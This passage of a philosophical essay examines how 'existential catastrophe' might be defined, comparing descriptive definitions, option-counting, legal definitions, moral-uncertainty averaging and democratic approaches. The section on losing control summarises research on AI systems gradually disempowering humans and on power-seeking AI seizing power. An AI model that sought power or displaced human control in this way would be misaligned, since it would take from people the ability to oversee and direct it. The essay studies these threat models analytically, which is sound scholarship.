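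A defender of the wager could reply that a decision is about what we should do, so worlds in which there is nothing we should do can't affect it. She could also repeat Kahane's prediction that we would stop caring if we really believed that nothing mattered. But the person deciding whether to accept Martha's offer cares about the children now, and she can care what happens to them even if nothing matters. Likewise, the father who thought about his head injury cared what would happen to his son.

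Carlsmith's objection is weaker against Kahane's own argument, which is about what to believe rather than which bets to accept. If nothing matters, someone who still believes that some things do will not usually burn anyone as a result. The premise that we have nothing to lose is much more dangerous when people use it to choose between policies. Suppose that someone gives moral realism a 1% chance and thinks that discovery is what matters if it is true. If it is false, she wants people to have the contented lives they want for themselves. Under the wager, she would have to oppose the settlement as if realism were certain, and give no weight to her own wishes or the settlers' in the other 99% of cases.

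Carlsmith suspects such conflicts are less common in practice. He thinks a wise and empowered future, in which people can understand these questions much better, is a sensible goal on most metaethical views. The settlers would give up that goal, since they have agreed to stop inquiring.

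## Can existential catastrophe be defined without any value words?

Error theorists can use the word "earthquake" because they can find out whether one has happened without deciding whether earthquakes are bad. If we could define "existential catastrophe" in the same way, people could use the term whatever they thought about moral facts, and two people with opposite values could agree on whether the chosen settlement is an existential catastrophe.

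Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, but she points out that it does not immediately follow that the definition has to mention badness.

### Why want a descriptive definition?

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord both suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. She considers two possible reasons. First, some scientific settings discourage explicit talk of value. A volcanologist might be willing to estimate the chance that an eruption would kill everyone, but hesitate to publish an estimate of the chance that it would ruin humanity's prospects for a good future. Second, descriptive and evaluative definitions work differently when people disagree about what is good.

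Greaves is not convinced that either reason favours a descriptive definition. Scientists can do descriptive work without one. We could use an evaluative definition to decide which events deserve attention, and scientists could then study those events under plainer names. For example, they could study how artificial intelligence might make a political system permanent.

A descriptive definition changes what people disagree about but doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose someone who values contentment and someone who values discovery adopt a descriptive definition that includes the settlement. They agree that the settlement is an existential catastrophe but disagree about how bad it is. If they use an evaluative definition instead, their disagreement is about whether the settlement is an existential catastrophe, since they agree that any such catastrophe is terrible. Greaves thinks neither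 kind of definition is clearly better for useful discussion.

The choice could still matter in practice, for example to a donor whose charity promises to prevent existential catastrophes. If the charity uses a descriptive definition, she knows what her money will help prevent, but she may not want to prevent all of it. If it uses an evaluative definition, she will want to prevent whatever fits the definition by her own standard, but she has to check that the charity shares that standard.

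Greaves also describes a general method for making an evaluative definition more descriptive, which is to replace or supplement its value words with descriptions that we believe pick out the important real cases. For example, someone who thinks that only happiness matters might replace "value" in Greaves's formula with "the number of happy years that people will live". She will think that nothing has changed, but someone who values discovery will think that she has changed the subject, because a long and happy future without discovery now counts as a success.

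The method also relies on factual beliefs. If the same person expected nearly all future lives to be happy, she might simplify further and count years of life. If she were wrong, a crowded and miserable future would qualify as a great success under her definition.

Greaves uses this method when she requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes the sadist whose enormous cruelty ends within a century. She notes that we could add more conditions, such as requiring that the catastrophe come from badly managed technology. Each addition makes the definition more informative but less widely applicable. The technology condition, for example, would exclude an asteroid that killed everyone.

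### Five candidates

We can test five candidate definitions on the cases discussed so far: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, an enforced tyranny like that of Orwell's Party, the chosen settlement, and variant B, in which everyone agrees to have no more children. We can also test them on a case of flourishing successors, in which people create conscious beings who are cleverer and happier than themselves, hand the world over to them, and die out peacefully.

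US law has two definitions, so it has two rows. We assume that humanity has not reached technological maturity when each event happens, and that the successors later reach it.

| Definition | Extinction | Collapse | Enforced tyranny | Chosen settlement | Variant B | Flourishing successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Never reaching technological maturity | Yes | Yes | Only if it holds technology back | Yes | Yes | No |
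| Irreversible loss of most options | Yes | Depends how we count | Depends how we count | Depends how we count | Yes | Probably not |
| Permanent loss of human control | Yes | Unclear | Not if the rulers are human | Arguably | Yes | Only if "human" means *Homo sapiens* |
| US law, "existential risk" | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Only if "human" means *Homo sapiens* |
| US law, "global catastrophic risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tyranny is a harm | Depends what counts as a setback | Depends what counts as a harm | Depends what counts as a harm |

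Writers on the subject disagree about the settlement and variant B, but most would want a definition to include the first three cases and exclude the last. Bostrom even suggests that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. No row clearly gives the results most writers would want.

### Premature extinction

The obvious descriptive definition is the extinction of the human species, which Greaves revises in several steps. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction should count. Our descendants might evolve into a new species without any loss, and they might leave Earth, so the definition cannot require them to be human or to live here. But if everything on Earth died, the survival of unrelated aliens elsewhere would not make up for it. She arrives at "the premature extinction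 of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

The word "premature" could contain a hidden value judgement. If it means "before humanity has done enough of what is worth doing", we can't apply it without knowing what is worth doing. It could instead mean "before the laws of physics make survival impossible". That involves no value judgement, but then humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe even if it lasted for trillions of years and ended one day before that point. Bostrom avoids both problems by taking "premature" to mean "before technological maturity".

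"Extinction" and "human" can be hard to define too. RAND (2024), a research organisation that assessed these risks for the US government, notes that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left. It also describes a dispute about people who upload their minds to computers. Some would regard them as humanity's continuation. Others might say that humanity had ended because, in their view, its survival requires bodies and a recognisable human culture, or the ability to undertake meaningful activities.

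The figure of 5,000 is arbitrary but not evaluative. We can disagree about whether a man of five foot ten is tall without disagreeing about whether it is good to be tall. "Meaningful" is evaluative, because two people who know exactly how the uploaded minds spend their days could disagree about whether any of it is meaningful.

Even with every value word removed, a definition that counts only extinction misses tyranny and collapse. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, a totalitarian regime rules the world for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime's takeover did the worst of the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still like the simplicity of the extinction definition, and recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that is all we mean.

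Greaves's use of "sentient" rather than "intelligent" also affects which outcomes the definition covers. Bostrom takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and machines that felt nothing might do all of this. If they replaced us, sentient life might end even though intelligent life continued. Greaves points out that this need not be a catastrophe, because the machines might go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

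### Technological maturity

A broader descriptive definition counts as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching what Bostrom calls technological maturity. He expects a mature civilisation to be able to settle space with probes that copy themselves, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run new kinds of minds. It need not have done any of these things, as long as it could do them easily and quickly.

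This definition includes both kinds of collapse that Bostrom distinguishes, one where civilisation never recovers and one where it keeps recovering and collapsing again, because civilisation doesn't reach maturity in either case. It also includes a world regime that permanently blocks new technology. Bostrom suggests that such a regime might use universal surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make its overthrow impossible. But a different regime might encourage technology and reach maturity while still imprisoning many people. Bostrom would call that a flawed realisation, which is one of his evaluative classes. A civilisation of unconscious machines could also reach maturity.

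Greaves writes that the only existing definitions that are purely descriptive are those that refer only to premature extinction. Bostrom's stagnation class is not a counterexample, because his full definition also needs his two evaluative classes to cover cases like the technologically advanced tyranny.

Maturity may also depend on people's attitudes, because it is partly a matter of productivity. To compare a country that makes bread with one that offers haircuts, economists usually add up what each produces at market prices, which depend partly on what people want. Someone also has to decide whether a civilisation with nearly perfect computers and poor medicine is mature. But we can use prices without believing that people want the right things, and a civilisation close to the limit in one field could probably catch up in others. So the definition does not seem to require a moral judgement.

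The more serious problem is that the definition groups together very different futures. Bostrom estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth. Suppose they all do, in happy societies with roughly today's technology, until the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. This definition counts that future as an existential catastrophe, just as it would if everyone died tomorrow. Someone who cares mostly about the resources of distant galaxies may accept this, since both futures leave those resources unused. Most other people would want a reason for putting the two in the same category.

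### Can we count options?

A definition based on what people are free to choose might work better. Bostrom argues that our present understanding of value may well be confused, so it is worth preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. One could adapt this advice to define an existential catastrophe as an irreversible loss of most of humanity's options. This definition seems neutral because options are useful to people with almost any values, but we would need a way to measure options to know when most of them have gone.

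Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) sets out three axioms for ranking sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. A ≿ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. If you have only one option, you have no choice, whatever that option is.
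- **Strict monotonicity.** {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- **Independence.** If x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

If the sets are finite, and the ranking is also transitive, these axioms imply that A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if A contains at least as many options. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

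We can see why by comparing two pairs that share no options, {a, b} and {c, d}. Indifference gives {a} ~ {c}, and independence lets us add b to both, so {a, b} ~ {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. So {a, b} ~ {c, d}, and the same method works for larger sets of equal size. Monotonicity ranks a pair above either of its members alone, and adding further options to both sides shows that any larger set ranks above any smaller one.

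The axioms use no value word except "freedom", which here means only having a choice. But before we can count options, we have to decide what counts as one. The table shows three ways of listing what humanity could do just before it agrees to the settlement.

| How we list the options | Options before | Options after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle, expand or die out | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| The same, but with 1,000 ways of running the settlement's festivals | 1,002 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
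| The same as the first, but with a million choices of which star to visit first | 1,000,002 | 1 | over 99.99% |

The settlement and the facts about what people could do are the same in every row. We would be making a value judgement if we called the second list silly because how people run their festivals matters much less than whether they ever leave Earth. A settler who loved festivals and had no interest in stars might find the third list just as silly.

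We could try to avoid the judgement by counting any two physically different futures as separate options. Then moving one grain of sand would create a new option, and the settlers would have more options than anyone could use. There might also be infinitely many options both before and after the settlement, and then we could not use the theorem to compare them, because it concerns finite sets.

A worse problem is that counting treats the loss of a terrible option just like the loss of a good one. If the world had ten regions, and each could allow or ban slavery, there would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible patterns. An irrevocable ban on slavery everywhere would leave only one of them, so humanity would have lost 99.9% of its options. An irrevocable law requiring every region to allow slavery would also leave only one. By this measure, both would be existential catastrophes of the same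 size.

A defender of counting might reply that slaves have very few options, so a ban creates far more freedom than it removes. That is a good reason to support the ban, but it counts individuals' options, while the definition was about what humanity as a whole could do. Under the ban, humanity could no longer permit slavery. If we add up each person's options instead, we have to compare what the slaves gain with what their owners lose. Most of us are sure that the slaves' gain outweighs the owners' loss without having counted the options on either side.

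The axioms were meant to describe having a choice, not to identify catastrophes, so this is no criticism of them. Bostrom doesn't think options are enough either. He wants humanity to gain more technology and better coordination, which would expand its options, but also to gain insight and keep its values from being "corrupted", so that it will recognise good options and choose them.

### Losing control of the future

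Existential catastrophe could also be defined as the permanent loss of human control over the future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this could happen without anyone seizing power. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because both need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. If AI systems did all this better and more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them do so. Eventually humans might become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which they consider an existential catastrophe.

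Kulveit and colleagues try to keep ethics out of their account of how societies work. They call a system aligned if it satisfies what humans want, and set aside whether it is ethical or just. Loss of control therefore seems promising as a descriptive definition, although the word "meaningfully" may require a judgement of value. People with no other influence could still choose their breakfast, and we don't count that as meaningful because we think it trivial compared with choosing their government.

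In one of the paper's scenarios, people remain rich while the economy turns to calculations they can't understand, for purposes that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Ord, regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life doesn't fall. The judgment that people have lost something of great value is a second step, made after establishing the fact that they have lost control.

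In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith makes that second step a separate premise, that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He points out that one can question this premise, because losing power to AI systems would be much less bad if they would by default try to create a good future. If we defined existential catastrophe as loss of control, the premise would be true by definition. But an optimist about AI could then agree that a catastrophe was coming and still doubt that it would be very bad.

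Carlsmith's word "unintentional" is useful because it is descriptive and would exclude cases where people deliberately hand over power to flourishing successors. But it would also exclude deliberate handovers to something dreadful, which matters because people could make a terrible wish on purpose, as in Bostrom's genie example.

Control is also hard to define. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. The paper also discusses a well-known theorem that treats power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent could want purely to help people. If we measured humanity's control this way, we would have to decide which goals to include, and the problem of counting options would return.

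We also have to specify who must keep control. The members of Orwell's Party are human, so under their rule humans still control the future. We could require most people to have some control, but most people who have ever lived had almost no influence over humanity's distant future and so had little to lose. After a collapse, the survivors would control very little, though nobody would have taken control from them. The settlers still run their own lives, but nobody can ever change humanity's course again.

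If "human" means *Homo sapiens*, handing the world to flourishing successors counts as a catastrophe, and few writers on the subject would accept that. If "human" includes successors, AI systems that seized power might also count, so their takeover would leave the future under "human" control. To exclude such systems, we could ask whether people approved of the transfer, but their approval might be mistaken. We could also ask whether the new beings deserved to inherit the world, but "deserved" is a value word.

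### What the law says

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the government to assess such risks. Taken literally, it includes the extinction of any people still alive when the sun overheats the Earth, because it does not use the word "premature". It excludes tyranny, collapse and the settlement.

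The Act's broader term, global catastrophic risk, closes most of these gaps because it covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". But "harm" and "set back" are value words. To set something back is to move it away from where it ought to go, or at least from where someone wants it to go. A critic would say that the settlement set civilisation back by ending inquiry and expansion, while the settlers would say that civilisation had reached the place it should be.

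In practice this may matter little, because the Act also lists examples of the threats it covers, including nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. An official with the list doesn't need a theory of harm to know that she should plan for an asteroid. This is Greaves's method again, since Congress supplemented its value words with descriptions of events it thought important. The list helps much less with a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

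RAND interpreted the Act broadly in its assessment. Because people disagree about what extinction and humanity are, it considered effects on well-being and the stability of institutions as well as the number of deaths. It also discussed a much more precise definition from a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over 10 million people or causes over $10 trillion in damage.

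That definition leaves little room for differences in values, but it produces odd results. RAND notes that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so by that standard two global catastrophes already happen every year. RAND infers that the definition must be meant for new and sudden events. But adding that condition may exclude slow harms, such as those of climate change. Such a threshold also counts only deaths and money, so a bloodless and prosperous tyranny would not reach it.

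### Does our reason for choosing a definition matter?

People proposed all these definitions to pick out things they thought terrible, but that reason for choosing a definition doesn't make its content evaluative. A town council might set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour because its members think that faster driving kills people and that this is bad. "Over 30 miles an hour" is still a description, and a driver who doesn't care about killing people can check whether it applies to him by looking at his speedometer.

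Greaves included "sentient" because she thinks a capacity for well-being is morally important, and Bostrom also chose technological maturity for an evaluative reason. Someone who rejected both judgements could still find out whether sentient life had ended or whether humanity had reached technological maturity. So an error theorist could use either definition without believing in any moral facts.

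But she couldn't use the definition alone to decide when to change it. An ambulance that does 50 miles an hour to reach a dying man is breaking the speed limit, but the council can sensibly make an exception because it knows what the limit is for. We would want to revise our definition in the same way if it counted an irrevocable ban on slavery as an existential catastrophe, or failed to count a tyranny with excellent technology. A realist would revise it by asking which futures are in fact terrible, and an error theorist by asking which futures she wants to prevent. Someone with no preference between any two futures could apply the original definition correctly, but would see no reason to revise it.

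## Can a definition be fair to rival values without being free of values?

A definition of existential catastrophe might contain value words and still be fair to people who disagree about what is valuable. There are at least four ways to attempt this. We could state our standard of value whenever we use the term, count only outcomes that are catastrophic by every reasonable standard, average over the standards we think might be right, or put off choosing a standard until humanity has had time to think.

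### The complaint against existing definitions

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field's dominant approach builds in three contested views. Transhumanists see value in ways of living that would be open only to modified humans or their digital successors. Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being across everyone who ever lives, so they count each extra happy person as an improvement. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future.

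Someone who holds all three views has good reason to class permanent stagnation with extinction, because both would waste an enormous amount of value. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to equate a nuclear war that soon kills everyone with a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. However, two events can belong to the same category without being equally bad.

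To show how unusual these views are, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unrepresentative view can be true, but they object to relying on a single unrepresentative view when nobody knows which view is right.

One reply is that the later definitions leave "value" and "potential" open, so anyone can fill them in. Cremer and Kemp grant this in theory but think the same values return in practice. They point out that Ord dwells admiringly on expansion into space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they see no explanation of why someone who cared mainly about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They give Bostrom some credit for stating his commitments openly, because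 readers can then reject them.

Another reply is that the badness of extinction doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. Greaves points to philosophers who think extinction might be enormously bad for reasons that don't involve adding up welfare. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give us reason to prevent extinction, but they doubt that many of those theories also imply that most of what matters lies in the distant future.

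### Naming the standard

The usual definition counts a happy future confined to Earth as an existential catastrophe. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) argues that this has an awkward result. If everyone came to accept a theory on which extra happy people add no value, their change of mind would itself be an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours theories that add up the value of lives, but doesn't think terminology should settle which theory is right.

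The term "suffering catastrophe", meaning suffering on an astronomical scale, has a similar problem. Under a standard that gives suffering enough weight, it would apply to a universe full of happy people who occasionally felt briefly sad about their ancestors. Arepo recommends that people who discuss such catastrophes state which population ethic they are using, meaning their view of how the number and quality of lives affect the value of a future.

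We could follow the same advice for every existential catastrophe. We would say that the chosen settlement is an existential catastrophe by the discovery standard but not by the contentment standard, instead of simply calling it one. The critic and the settler could both accept this, just as people who disagree about gambling can agree that it is legal in Nevada and illegal in Utah. An error theorist could accept it too, if we described the standards without claiming that either was correct.

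Labels would also make published estimates easier to understand. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction, although Ord's figure also covers other outcomes. A separate figure for each standard would make that mistake less likely.

However, to say that the settlement must not happen, a critic has to endorse a standard, not just name one. If she only tells the settlers that their plan is a catastrophe by the discovery standard, they can agree with her and carry on.

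Someone must also decide which standards to report. Suppose a government publishes the chance of a catastrophe by the contentment standard and by the discovery standard, but not by any standard that includes animals. Even if every figure were accurate, people who care about animals could reasonably complain that the report was unfair.

### Counting only what every reasonable standard condemns

We could instead look for events that people with very different values all condemn. An event would then be an existential catastrophe if, by every reasonable standard, it makes humanity's future far worse than it would otherwise have been. If this is true by no reasonable standard, the event isn't an existential catastrophe. If it is true by some reasonable standards but not others, the definition leaves the case undecided.

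The table applies four standards to three cases, assuming that humanity would otherwise have spread into space. In permanent misery, everyone lives in constant pain, and nobody learns or achieves anything. Antinatalists think bringing people into existence is always bad.

| Standard | Permanent misery | Chosen settlement | Painless extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Condemned | Not condemned | Condemned |
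| Discovery and achievement | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |
| Antinatalism | Condemned | Not condemned | Not condemned |
| As little suffering as possible | Condemned | Not condemned | Not condemned |

Permanent misery is an existential catastrophe whichever of these standards we admit. If we admit both contentment and discovery, we can't classify the settlement. Extinction, the standard example of an existential catastrophe, qualifies if those are the only two standards, but it is disputed and so doesn't qualify if we also admit antinatalism or the view that we should simply minimise suffering.

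A definition can be useful even if it leaves a few gaps. Greaves notes that the probabilities in her definition may leave some gaps. If rational people can have different degrees of confidence given the same evidence, the claim that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe could be true relative to some of those degrees of confidence and false relative to others.

The size of the gaps depends on whom we call reasonable. Admitting another standard can remove items from the list of existential catastrophes but can never add any. If we admitted every standard, nothing would be left on the list, since a sadist might welcome permanent misery. We exclude the sadist because we think cruelty is bad, not on grounds of logic, since his preferences could be perfectly consistent.

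Almost everyone will accept that judgement, but excluding antinatalists is much more controversial. They can argue that every life contains some suffering, and that people who never exist don't miss life's pleasures. If we exclude antinatalists because we want extinction to count as an existential catastrophe, that preference is the only reason it counts.

Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that *most* theories of value would reject, which they think would be easier than agreeing on what humanity's potential is. This doesn't require unanimity, so extinction might qualify again. But we would need a way to count theories. If utilitarians split over whether some pleasures are better than others, there would be more utilitarian theories without any more reason to believe utilitarianism.

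Greaves notes that people who agree on which events count as existential catastrophes could still disagree about how bad those events are. For example, two people might both condemn permanent misery but disagree about whether it would be twice as bad if it affected twice as many people. They might then disagree about how much we should give up to prevent it.

### What people think about extinction

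It is easier to count the people who think an outcome is bad than the moral theories on which it is bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of Americans and one of Chinese people about possible human extinction in the next hundred years. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 7–9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. Most of the Americans asked about their assumptions had imagined an event involving a great deal of suffering. They thought painless extinction would be less bad, though still bad on average.

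People who agree that extinction would be bad may disagree about why. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of peace and two wars. They asked people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most participants ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Someone who thinks the main loss in extinction is the future should say the step from 80% to 100% is worse, even though it kills fewer people.

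The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
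| It kills people, and participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. Sterilising everyone resembles variant B, but without the consent. The researchers also recruited a separate sample of people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought the step to extinction was worse.

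Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and tend to neglect the long term. They suggest that people might see extinction as uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully, and report that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see it that way. This evidence is only suggestive, because reflective people may differ from others in many ways, including in what they value.

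The description of the wonderful future also partly explains why participants agreed so strongly about it. They read that it would be better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness. Someone who valued discovery could assume it contained a great deal of discovery, and someone who valued contentment could imagine something like the chosen settlement. They would have given the same answer about extinction without agreeing on what extinction would destroy.

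Even complete agreement would not make a definition free of values, because it would still depend on the values everyone shared. A definition based on what 70% of people condemn favours their values over those of the other 30%. One based on what everyone condemns favours nobody today, but people's values may change, as they did on slavery. The settlers were also unanimous, and we started by asking whether they were right.

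### Averaging over rival standards

Someone who can't decide between contentment and discovery could take both into account. Suppose she has some credence, or degree of confidence, in each standard and none in any other. She can work out how much value the settlement would destroy by each standard and average the results, weighted by her credences.

In the example used earlier, humanity's expected future is worth 100 and extinction 0 by both standards. The settlement destroys 10 units by the contentment standard and 80 by the discovery standard. If her credence in the discovery standard is *p*, her expected loss is

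10(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 10 + 70*p*.

With α at 0.5, the settlement is an existential catastrophe if this is more than 50, so *p* must be greater than 4/7, or about 57%. She should call the settlement an existential catastrophe if she is 60% confident in the discovery standard, but not if she is 55% confident, even though she would still think discovery is more likely to be the right standard.

This calculation assumes that a unit of value by one standard is comparable to a unit by the other. We made the units match by giving extinction and the expected future the same values on both scales. That may look fair, but a believer in discovery could object that there is much more at stake if she is right than if the settlers are. Suppose each unit on the discovery scale is worth *k* units on the contentment scale. The settlement is then an existential catastrophe if

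10(1 − *p*) + 80*kp* > 0.5[100(1 − *p*) + 100*kp*],

which simplifies to *p* > 4/(4 + 3*k*). When *k* is 1, this gives 4/7 as before. When *k* is 2, a credence of just over 40% is enough, and when *k* is 100, she needs only about 1.3%. She could be almost certain that contentment is all that matters and still have to call the settlement a catastrophe.

The choice of *k* can therefore matter more than how plausible anyone finds the standards. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar worry about existing methods for handling moral uncertainty, saying that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh its rivals once we assume a large future population. Each extra life adds to what is at stake for a total utilitarian, so an enormous population has much the same effect as a large *k*.

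We could stop one standard from dominating by setting extinction at 0 and the expected future at 100 on every standard. But an antinatalist thinks extinction would be better than the expected future, so her scale can't be adjusted to fit those values. We could include her by setting the worst possible future at 0 and the best at 100 on each standard. But this would generally change how confident someone had to be in discovery before the settlement qualified, and no way of matching the scales is obviously the fair one.

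Metaethical views also differ on what the credences are about. A realist who is 60% confident in the discovery standard thinks it is 60% likely to be the true one. A subjectivist can be unsure what she would want after reflection or, if other people's attitudes count, what they want. A constructivist can be unsure what follows from her standpoint. An error theorist who is certain that there are no moral facts has no moral credences to average, though she may still be unsure what she wants.

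An expressivist can worry that she would change her mind if she knew more, but she also has to distinguish how bad she thinks something is from how confident she is that it's bad. A person can be sure that stubbing her toe is slightly bad, and unsure whether the end of humanity would be terrible or not bad at all. The strength of disapproval can't represent both badness and confidence, so the expressivist needs a more complicated account of moral judgement.

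Averaging doesn't help people who have made up their minds. If the critic is certain of the discovery standard and the settler of the contentment standard, they will disagree as much as before. We could weight the standards by how many people accept them, but that would be a compromise between people, and someone who was certain might see no reason to compromise.

### Putting off the question

According to *Democratising Risk*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum, a condition he calls existential security, and then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. Meanwhile, we could treat as an existential catastrophe anything that would permanently prevent us from completing that discussion or acting on its conclusions.

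People with very different values might accept this as a temporary definition, since most of them would like more time to think. Extinction, collapse and permanent tyranny would probably all qualify. Because the chosen settlement ends inquiry, it would also qualify if the settlers agreed to it before the reflection was complete.

Cremer and Kemp object that we need to know what our potential is before we can identify threats to it. If the Long Reflection is supposed to tell us, we can't know beforehand whether we have made ourselves secure. They consider the reply that some threats are obvious. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could rule out many plausibly good futures at once. They think this reply works for extinction but helps little beyond it.

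They also doubt that we can become secure without choosing between conflicting values. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological disasters might require constant surveillance of everyone. One person might see this as necessary to keep humanity's options open, while another might see it as the kind of tyranny we were trying to avoid. A transhumanist may regard slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while others see faster progress as the danger.

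An antinatalist would also object that the Long Reflection might last for thousands of years, and new generations would have to be born to take part in it. A defender could reply that humanity can still choose to die out later, whereas it can't choose to come back from extinction. This is a good reason to wait if we are unsure whether extinction would be bad. But the antinatalist thinks that every birth in the meantime is bad, so in her view the delay itself would do great harm.

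Suppose the reflection goes well, and after ten thousand years of careful discussion everyone agrees to the settlement. The settlement could still be a catastrophe if the reflection was like a criminal trial, where there is a right answer to discover and the procedure can miss it. A realist would probably take this view. So could a subjectivist who appeals to idealised attitudes, if the actual discussion fell short of her ideal, though the longer and better the discussion is, the harder it is to believe that it fell short. But if humanity's potential is by definition whatever the reflection concludes it is, the settlement can't be a catastrophe. That definition is a form of constructivism, so by adopting it we have already chosen a standard, not postponed the choice.

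Ord doesn't seem willing to accept just any conclusion. Cremer and Kemp quote his warning about desired dystopias in which people "completely renounce further technological progress". He has in mind choices corrupted by ideology or manipulation, so he could consistently accept the same decision from people who had reflected well. But we would then need a way to tell whether they had reflected well without looking at what they decided. Otherwise, we might conclude that their reflection had gone wrong just because we disliked the result.

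The participants could also decide to live as the settlers do without making the arrangement irreversible. If they were confident in their conclusion, they would have little to fear from letting their descendants reconsider it.

### Letting everyone decide

Cremer and Kemp don't think we can safely wait for a Long Reflection. They want researchers to study how likely extinction and other global catastrophes are, and to treat two ethical questions separately: whether extinction would be bad, and which forms of society are good. On the ethical questions, they recommend a more diverse field, public surveys, and assemblies in which ordinary citizens deliberate about the futures they prefer. They also want such assemblies to consider risk-reduction policies before anyone implements them.

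One of their arguments for democracy is that it leads to better judgements. They cite work by Hong and Page suggesting that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group, even if its individual members are less accurate. This supports consulting many kinds of people about how likely a nuclear war is to destroy agriculture, but it supports asking them whether the settlement would be a catastrophe only if that question has a correct answer. A relativist who thinks it doesn't could still accept another of their arguments, that humanity's future is a communal project and nobody should exclude a view from it without a compelling reason. But this is a moral claim about fairness, and people who care more about good outcomes than fair procedures may reject it.

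Democratic procedures also give no vote to people not yet born, who would have to live with the result. Assemblies of everyone now alive might approve the chosen settlement, as the settlers did. If the assemblies' approval were enough to rule out a catastrophe, the definition would use the choosers' attitudes as its standard.

It also isn't clear that an unrepresentative field is unfair. People who study the distant future tend to care about it unusually strongly, just as people who run cat shelters tend to care more than most about cats. Everyone may do better by their own standards if each group concentrates on what it cares about most. This defence is much weaker when researchers recommend policies that would affect everyone, such as global surveillance.

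It is also hard to decide how much influence a view should have without asking whether it is right. Geographers, for example, don't reserve posts for people who think the Earth is flat. Cremer and Kemp allow experts to dismiss the public's moral intuitions if they have strong arguments. A realist can say such an argument shows the public is mistaken. Many anti-realists could say only that the argument would change people's minds if they thought it through, and the way to find out is to put it to them.
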